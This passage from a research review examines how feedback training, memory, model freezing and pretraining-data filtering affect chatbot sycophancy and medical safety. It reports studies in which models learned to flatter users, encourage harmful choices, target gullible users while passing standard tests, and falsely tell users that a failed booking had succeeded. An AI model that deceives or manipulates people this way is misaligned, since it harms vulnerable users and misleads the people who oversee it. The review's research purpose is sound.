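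They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, since that person may share the mistake. Thumbs-up ratings come from these people. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which examines three collections of ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6 percentage points in an older Anthropic collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

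For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. This would be expected if people are easily pleased by replies that agree with them, but the two collections differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation.

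### How much of the sycophancy comes from ratings

Ratings are often blamed for nearly all of a chatbot's sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three open model families whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user pushed back. The second measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinion when it had two options. The third measured validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's premises in personal advice. These are the averages across the three models:

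| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the second and third tests came with fine-tuning. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In the first test the base models were the most sycophantic, perhaps because little in their training favored sticking to an answer.

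This is good evidence that a company could not avoid sycophancy just by discarding its ratings. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data, because the study did not test training on ratings from a chatbot's own users. Other training choices can have similar effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 when the user had stated a mistaken belief.

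Replacing users with an automated judge does not necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Although nobody mentioned sycophancy, one set of instructions rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on instructions emphasising these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its replies, compared with 36.9% for instructions that emphasised the opposite. The difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement.

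### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from real users probably did contribute to harmful answers in one case that OpenAI has described. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

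The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish a separate test of each change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

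It is easier to see why OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests a model had to pass measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. Trials of this kind count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the same measure it had just used to train it. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well in such a trial.

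On the evening of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of the company's first announcement, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a comment collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

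### Training on simulated users

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this can get much worse. They started with a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on its highest- and lowest-rated replies, then had it answer new messages. They used about 128,000 opening situations, most of them conversations with a chatbot therapist.

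In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them, and its replies became more extreme as training continued. In another setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

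All the users in the original therapy experiment rewarded bad advice, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to give it. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with only 2% of users who would reward bad advice. The model learned to give it to those users and continued to give the other 98% appropriate advice. A model earns the most total reward by telling the two groups apart, because treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one group. The users' background descriptions made this easier by hinting that some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints.

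Such a model would be hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

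Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The experiment is good evidence that training a chatbot on user approval can make it single out vulnerable people, but it does not measure how often real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to relapse.

At Meta, Nie and colleagues found users' signals too noisy to serve as the main reward and relied mainly on trained annotators. They used predictions of a thumbs-up, or of whether the user would write again within ten minutes, only to help select training examples. Even so, the twelfth version of their chatbot had problems. A scoring model rated its replies higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' messages but only 43.7% on internal ones. The new version also used far more emojis, and the team's measure of how deeply people engaged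 fell by 2.9%. In response, the team limited how strongly it optimized for high scores.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on the depth measure. But engagement can't show whether people talked for longer because the chatbot was helpful or because it flattered them. The main measures of reply quality that the team lists don't include sycophancy, but they do include positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% of replies to 60%.

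### Harm within a single conversation

A chatbot can also come to give harmful answers within a conversation, without further training. If it agrees that the user's neighbours are spying on them, that agreement becomes part of the text it continues, which makes further agreement more likely.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI blamed an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself. The update had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread too closely, including extremist posts by users.

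The effect in private conversations is usually slower. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), later published in *Nature Medicine*, tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated mental health conversations. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want, such as reassurance, permission for something risky or confirmation of a belief. It played each kind of user three times with every chatbot, for at most ten exchanges, and another model scored the chatbots' replies for 13 kinds of risk.

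The chatbots gave concerning replies to almost every kind of simulated user, most often to those with psychosis or mania. Replies generally became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply for the same two conditions. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and in others the chatbot returned to safe replies after concerning ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall risk and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok's.

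Many of the harmful replies would have been kind in another conversation. For example, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether a door handle has contaminated them, and the chatbot says they are fine. The relief makes them more likely to ask again, which keeps the disorder going. Most people who ask this question benefit from that answer, so average user ratings would probably favour it. The researchers suggest that training for general supportiveness may have taught the chatbots to reassure users this way.

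Risk may rise over a conversation partly because the user's messages become more difficult, since the simulated user was trying to draw out bad replies and could push harder each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was also one of the chatbots tested, which may have affected its good result. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the published version, replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer, which is better evidence that a chatbot's own replies matter. The university also warns that these were stress tests and do not show how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

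Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) similarly reports that six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers to direct prompts about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation. A test with a single message would miss much of this trouble.

### Stored memory

Many chatbots now keep notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in the laboratory.

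The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that the model might need to challenge. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase. Long conversations about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while long personal ones raised it by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user.

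The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The tests used tidy, complete profiles of invented people, and real memories are patchier. Still, a developer could act on this with fairly little effort, for instance by leaving the profile out when someone asks a factual question.

Several lawsuits allege that these mechanisms have contributed to serious harm. Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* describes a complaint that Michael Lines, a ChatGPT user with bipolar disorder, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o treated a manic episode as a spiritual calling, and that when Lines wrote that he feared he was deluded, it told him that doubt was part of confirming what is real. It says that the chatbot later spoke to him as God, and that these exchanges contributed to a suicide attempt,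 which he survived. It also describes ChatGPT's memory as a psychiatric profile that kept him talking.

No court has yet decided whether the chatbot caused any of this. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaint. Brinsa points out that the worst of the alleged exchanges took place in March 2025, so the April update cannot explain them. Brinsa also notes that the claim about memory conflates separate things, including the context of a single chat. If the quotations are accurate, the conversation itself might be enough to explain the exchanges.

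### What freezing a model prevents

One remedy is to freeze the model, meaning that the developer stops changing its weights. Users' messages and ratings then cannot train the chatbot to answer other people differently. A frozen model is also easier to test, because people use the same version that passed the tests. But freezing does not undo earlier training, so a model that has already learned to flatter people will keep doing so.

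Freezing a model's weights also doesn't stop context from changing its answers. The chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study had fixed weights during every conversation, and so did the models that became more sycophantic when they received a profile. Other parts of the product can change too. According to xAI, a change in Grok's instructions caused it to go from ordinary replies to praising Hitler, and OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours by changing its instructions. A developer who wants a stable chatbot has to control the system prompt, the memory and any retrieval as strictly as the weights.

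The drawback of freezing a model is that users can no longer help correct it. Nie and colleagues found in real conversations that their chatbot often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. After they trained it on those failures, the error rate on a set of difficult examples fell from 75% to 1.5%. Over the 15 versions, unnecessary refusals on users' messages fell from more than 20% to less than 5%. In medicine, a frozen model will also become outdated when guidelines change. Newer chatbots were mostly safer in the mental health conversations, so freezing an old one could preserve faults that its successor no longer has.

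A more sensible approach is probably to freeze each version while people use it, collect reports of its mistakes, and release a corrected version only after testing. The company can use these reports without training the model to maximise thumbs-up ratings. For example, a clinician can read a complaint about a bad reply and write a better reply.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows something similar for medical devices that contain AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can instead ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

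- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- the methods it will use to develop, test and release them, including the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how it will control the risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. It must describe in advance how the device may change, and changes outside the plan may need another review. The FDA's guidance covers updates that software makes automatically and those that people make by hand.

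This works most easily when there is a clear measure of success, such as the share of tumours that a scanner's software finds. For a chatbot, the plan would need tests for sycophancy and for long conversations, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025. The rules also apply only to products that the FDA regulates as medical devices, and whether a product counts as one depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the rules, even if many users ask it about their medication, and its developer can change it overnight.

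## Filtering harmful text out before training

To keep harmful text from shaping a model's weights at all, a developer has to remove it from the corpus before pretraining. Freezing the model afterward does not remove what it has already learned from web text.

Filtering is common, but companies usually describe it briefly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developers removed "not safe for work" material and unneeded personal data from the model's corpus. They left filters for individual harms to future work and gave the model separate safety training after pretraining.

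### How a filter works

Checking billions of pages carefully would cost too much, so a filter often works in stages. In the first stage, a program can search each page for words on a list and keep any page with fewer than, say, two of them. The other pages go to a classifier, a small model trained on examples of harmful and harmless pages. The classifier scores each page from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pages more likely to be harmful, and the program removes every page that scores above a threshold the developer has chosen.

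A false negative is a harmful page that stays in the corpus, and a false positive is a harmless page that the filter removes. Suppose a corpus has a million pages, 10,000 of them harmful, and the word list stops 80,000 pages, 9,000 of them harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removes 90% of the harmful pages it reads and 5% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises those figures to 98% and 20%.

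| Filter | Harmful pages removed | Harmful pages left | Harmless pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 9,000 | 1,000 | 71,000 |
| Word list, then classifier at 0.5 | 8,100 | 1,900 | 3,550 |
| Word list, then classifier at 0.2 | 8,820 | 1,180 | 14,200 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 removes another 720 harmful pages, but it also removes another 10,650 harmless ones. No threshold can remove the 1,000 harmful pages that the word list missed. The harmless pages removed are those that most resemble harmful ones, such as guidelines on overdose or accounts by people who have recovered from an eating disorder.

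In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind to remove text on one hazardous scientific subject. Its word list let through about 92% of documents, and the whole filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead had two classifiers score each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used the higher score. This produces more false positives, but a harmful page gets through only if both classifiers miss it.

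### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early large study of how filtering affects the finished model, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, changing the corpus each time. For the toxicity experiments, they filtered text with Perspective, a classifier trained on rated comments from online forums, using thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. The strictest filter removed 39% of the web corpus C4.

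Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after being fine-tuned to do so. The models that recognised it best were trained on a corpus from which the *least* toxic pages had been removed. This matters for a chatbot that has to notice when a user is describing abuse or quoting a threat.

The filtered models also did worse on questions unrelated to toxicity. With the strictest filter, their average score on question-answering tests fell by 2.7%. Even with a looser filter, set at a threshold of 0.9, which removed only 5% of the pages, the score on biomedical questions fell by 3.0%.

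Training on less text could explain some of this loss, but the kind of text removed also mattered. Removing the least toxic 8% of pages raised the average score by 1.7%, and removing the 9% that a separate classifier rated lowest for quality raised it by 2.5%.

Toxic text was often well written. Books contained more profane and sexual language than the other sources in the study's second corpus, but they also scored high for quality. Leaving out the books made the model less toxic but worse at answering questions. Filtering only for quality made models more toxic.

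### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that a model needs some toxic text in its training data to recognise toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such text could also make toxicity easier to suppress later. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus.

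Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. While it processes text, a model represents that text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some of them overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and measure it for concept $i$ as

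$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length one, and $j$ runs over all the other concepts. $E_i$ is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other one, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity overlapped heavily with the one for frank talk about the body, pushing a model away from toxicity would also push it away from talking about bodies.

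In a toy model with twelve features in four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it made it less entangled. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement directly in the Olmo models, but they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity from a model's activations slightly more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan data.

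The researchers then tried to make the finished models less toxic, either with a written instruction to be respectful or by steering, which shifts the activations away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training text | Treatment | Toxicity after text about minority groups | Toxicity after web openings | Loss |
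|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

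Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering applied to both, it was less toxic, and its loss was nearly the same. Strong steering reduced its toxicity score to 2.6 but made it much worse at writing ordinary text. Its loss of 3.23 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 4%, compared with 7% before steering.

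Preference training also worked better after exposure to 4chan text. The resulting model had a toxicity score of 27.5 on the first test, compared with 38.9 for the C4 model. Fine-tuning alone made little difference. The benefit from steering peaked at about 10% 4chan text, though the best share could well differ for a larger model. These scores measure offensive language, so they can't show whether training a model on bad medical advice would make it easier to train the model later not to give such advice.

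### Training on only the safest text

Maini and colleagues looked at compliance with harmful requests instead of offensive language. Their SafeLM models have 1.7 billion weights. After pretraining, each version went through the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and then complied with almost none of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. Even harmless training of this kind can weaken safeguards, so it tests how deep the safe behaviour goes. These are the attack success rates afterwards:

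| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals made from pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

A language model rewrote pages, keeping their information but adding context. It turned one page, little more than a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. For the most harmful pages, the model wrote dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and gives a reason. The moral education texts were articles, based on these dialogues, about why the behaviour is harmful.

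Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is fairly weak evidence for this, because the safest pages were also fewer and less varied. The fall to 20.0% is more convincing, and it fits Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples of AI behaviour helped more than removing discussion of AI. The rate fell to about 8% when Maini and colleagues also marked harmful passages with a warning label during pretraining and had the software avoid continuations likely to lead to that label.

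Sam and colleagues later tested when to add the rewritten pages and refusals to the training data. Their models also had 1.7 billion weights and learned from 600 billion tokens. The models trained on safe text, with this treated text added from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the treated text was added after 20% or 60%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, adding it after 20% gave the best result. When the software also used warning labels to steer the reply, adding the treated text from the start worked better.

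Models that started earlier also saw more treated text in total, so the comparison does not fully separate timing from amount. But the models did not become steadily safer as the amount rose, so timing probably has its own effect. The model that saw treated text from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model that never saw it. These results do not independently confirm the SafeLM findings, since all five researchers had also worked on SafeLM and reused its data.

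### Removing a body of knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues had much more success with filtering, but they were trying to remove knowledge of a subject instead of a kind of behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the hazardous subject. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about the removed subject, over ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

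When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered models could find the answer about as well as unfiltered ones. Filtering the training corpus therefore gives little protection if the chatbot can retrieve the same information from the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this limitation could be useful, because a company could give trusted professionals access to a library that it withholds from everyone else.

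Rathi and Radford tested a finer filter, which works on single tokens, using medicine as a convenient stand-in for dangerous subjects. They filter tokens because a good page can contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject, as in their example of an article about water-saving farming that mentions salmonella. A classifier labels each token using the words on both sides of it. During training, they either leave the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replace them with blanks.

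The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did. Token filtering was also far more thorough. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model did, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with little or no loss in other subjects.

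The experiment also gives some idea of how a chatbot behaves if its developer removes medical text and does nothing else. The filtered models did not decline medical questions. Some answers were gibberish, but others were fluent and wrong. One reply about dry lips listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes.

A developer can train a filtered model to refuse instead. After the same refusal training, the model trained on text with blanks refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, but did not refuse other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering also made it harder for a model to distinguish medical fields, such as neurology and infectious disease. A filtered model could learn to refuse all medical questions, but it would have difficulty judging which ones are dangerous.

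Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then needs more training to recover its other abilities.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering worked well for them but badly in the SafeLM and 4chan experiments because it removes knowledge more reliably than propensities. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part can leave a lasting gap in the model's knowledge. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request, needs no precise facts and can emerge from many kinds of text. They suspect that a model may need to be trained on examples of bad behaviour to avoid it.

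Rathi and Radford's results support this and suggest a reason for it. Their filtered model could refuse medical questions just by distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in a cruel sentence also occur in harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested several versions of SafeLM and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain into harmful behaviour.

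But filtering does affect propensities somewhat. It reduced toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' models, and Tice and colleagues' base model chose the harmful option less often after they removed most discussion of AI from its training data. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible as a claim about whether protection survives later training than as a claim about how a base model behaves.

By this reasoning, filtering would do little about a chatbot that answers "I feel depressed" with "same, nothing helps", because the reply uses only ordinary words and the harm comes from the chatbot's habit of giving it. The claim that magnets cure arthritis is more like knowledge, because it is specific and comes from relatively few pages. Removing those pages might well help, since Jia and colleagues found that models' answers tended to follow the share of documents supporting a claim. But none of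 the filtering experiments tested false health claims.

### When safe facts imply harmful answers

The hypothesis also assumes that a model cannot work out the missing knowledge from the text that remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this in an artificial medical world called MedSafetyWorld. (This is a different team from the one that added 4chan posts.) The researchers decided which drugs, alone or in pairs, lead to which outcomes, and wrote all of the training text from those rules. They therefore knew exactly what each model had and had not read. The text contained four kinds of statement:

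| | Safe outcome | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to outcome | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Drug B causes heart failure |
| From outcome to drug | Lower blood pressure can come from drug A | Heart failure can come from drug B |

Only the statement at the bottom right counts as harmful in this world, because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure and is looking for a drug to do it. The statement above it is an ordinary side-effect warning.

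The models were very small, with 135 million weights, and learned from about 2.5 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, all of them refused direct requests for harm. The researchers then measured how often the models complied when someone tried to get around the refusals, and how often they complied after harmless fine-tuning:

| Change to the pretraining text | Attempts to get around refusals | After harmless fine-tuning |
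|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Explicitly harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about harmful outcomes removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The first model was trained on the statement that drug B causes heart failure, but not on the reverse, that heart failure can come from drug B. Its training data also included many safe facts stated in both directions, so it could learn to reverse a statement and apply this to the warning about drug B.

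Removing the warnings as well closed this route, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the harmless questions included ones about side effects, which the remaining training text didn't cover. Li and colleagues add that too little text was left for the model to answer harmless questions well.

Much of medical safety consists of knowing about harm, so a developer cannot filter out dangerous medical information and keep all the useful information. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together needs to know what harm the combination can do, and a person who wanted to cause that harm would need the same fact. A pharmacist has to know at what dose a medicine becomes poisonous, and so does a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets.

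This helps to explain why O'Brien and colleagues succeeded. Their stricter filter removed every document with enough listed terms, whether or not it was harmful, much as the third model in MedSafetyWorld lost every statement about harmful outcomes. That was acceptable because the subject was narrow and most users never ask about it. Filtering seems able to remove knowledge when the rest of the corpus doesn't imply it and users don't need the neighbouring facts. Users of a medical chatbot usually do need those facts, and the rest of its corpus often implies what was removed.

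Rewriting harmful text worked less well than removing it in MedSafetyWorld, although rewriting had helped SafeLM. One likely reason is that a warning about drug B still states what drug B does, so rewriting keeps the information needed for a harmful answer. The lynching postcard page differs because its risk came from how it presented its subject.

An artificial world with simple rules may exaggerate the problem, since every fact in it is easy to reverse, but image generators have a similar problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained only on pictures that a classifier had labelled safe still had an unsafe-output rate of 16.6%. Requiring four classifiers to agree that each picture was safe lowered the rate only to 13.6%, so mislabelled pictures explain little of it. Later fine-tuning on only safe pictures raised the rate.

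### Teaching a model to check itself

Li and colleagues propose leaving the warnings in and teaching the model to judge what it writes, a method they call safety reflection. A program divides the pretraining text into passages of roughly 100 words, and a small classifier adds a label of safe or unsafe after each one. The text stops after an unsafe label. A model trained on this text learns to label its own output in the same way and to stop after an unsafe label.

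In MedSafetyWorld, this cut compliance to 7.6% when someone tried to get around the refusals and to 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0%, so the model lost none of the useful knowledge. The researchers then trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real web text with verdicts. It recognised 91% of unsafe responses but raised slightly more false alarms than a model that saw verdicts only after pretraining, which recognised 80%. Versions with 135 million to 4 billion weights showed similar benefits.

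The protection from safety reflection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. When other people could retrain the model and run it as they liked, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Safety reflection therefore suits a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers better than a model anyone can download.

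The verdicts also depend on how the classifier defines unsafe text. One that flags categories such as violence would probably miss politely worded bad advice, as toxicity classifiers do. It would also have trouble detecting omission errors, because a reply that leaves out a referral may contain nothing unsafe.

### What small models leave unknown

The largest language models in these experiments had 6.9 billion weights and learned from less than a tenth as many tokens as Olmo 3 did in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold conversations, and tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. The companies with the most capable chatbots have published little about how well their filters work.

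There are reasons to think filtering could work better on larger models, and reasons to think it could work worse. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments add to this concern by suggesting that the number of missed examples could matter more than their share of the corpus.

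A more capable model might also be better at inferring harmful answers from safe facts. MedSafetyWorld doesn't show whether this is true, because the models Li and colleagues trained there all had 135 million weights. Current frontier models can reason through many steps before they answer, so they may depend far less on the corpus than a small model that has only learned to reverse a sentence.

Most developers of medical chatbots don't control this filtering, because they start with a model whose training data another company has already filtered. They can, however, choose the medical text they add.

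## Training models on medical text

A developer can add medical text in three ways, which leave different amounts of web text behind in the finished model.

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from medical text, not from web text. In continued pretraining, the developer trains a general model further on medical text, so the model still builds on what it learned from the web. Fine-tuning on medical questions and answers uses far less text, and the model again builds on its web pretraining.

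Developers who continue pretraining often keep some web text in the mixture, because further training on research abstracts alone may make a model worse at ordinary language. *BioMamba* (2024) used a mixture of 80% abstracts from PubMed (a database of medical research), 10% web pages from C4 and 10% Wikipedia. The resulting models scored within 3 percentage points of the originals on six general tests.

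Medical training text can come from the web. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues built a German medical corpus from FineWeb2, a multilingual collection of web pages. A language model instructed to accept only accurate, scientific text labelled about 260,000 pages. A smaller classifier trained on those labels then selected 7.3 million of the 427.7 million documents. The researchers warn that the corpus probably still contains misinformation and harmful content.

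Fine-tuning data can also derive from web text. Examples that doctors write or check are the best kind but are expensive, according to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Many developers therefore have a larger general model write the examples, so the medical model learns indirectly from the web text used to train the larger one.

### Small clinical models in 2023

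*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) makes the best case for training from scratch. The researchers trained versions of T5, a Google model, on notes from MIMIC, a hospital database. They fine-tuned each version for tasks such as deciding whether a statement follows from a patient's notes, or finding the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report. The last column shows how closely the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, out of 100.

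| Weights | Pretraining text | Statements about notes | Radiology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Web | 81.8% | 66.2 |
| 220 million | Web, then hospital notes | 85.2% | 68.9 |
| 220 million | Hospital notes only | 85.5% | 71.0 |
| 770 million | Web | 84.9% | 70.0 |
| 770 million | Hospital notes only | 87.2% | 74.5 |
| 3 billion | Web | 86.9% | 72.9 |

The 770-million-weight model trained only on hospital notes did slightly better than a web-trained model almost four times its size. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations, half-sentences and typing errors that are rare on the web and in journals, so a small model improves a lot by training on them. The version that continued training from an existing model may have done worse than the one trained from scratch only because the researchers chose a poor learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes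 the weights.

Clinical models with 345 million weights also beat GPT-3, which is about 500 times larger. That comparison was less even, since GPT-3 was given only a few examples of each task in its prompt, while the clinical models were fine-tuned on the task.

None of these small models was a chatbot. The notes came to about 2 billion tokens, and the models made more than 15 passes through them in training. Olmo 3's pretraining used nearly 3,000 times as much text as there was in the notes. Hospital notes alone are probably too few and too uniform to teach a model to hold a conversation. They also contain private information that a model may repeat, which limits who can have access to the model.

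### Medical models and the models they started from

Researchers measure what medical text adds by comparing a medical model with the general model it started from. Both have the same size and design, so the extra training should account for most of the difference between them.

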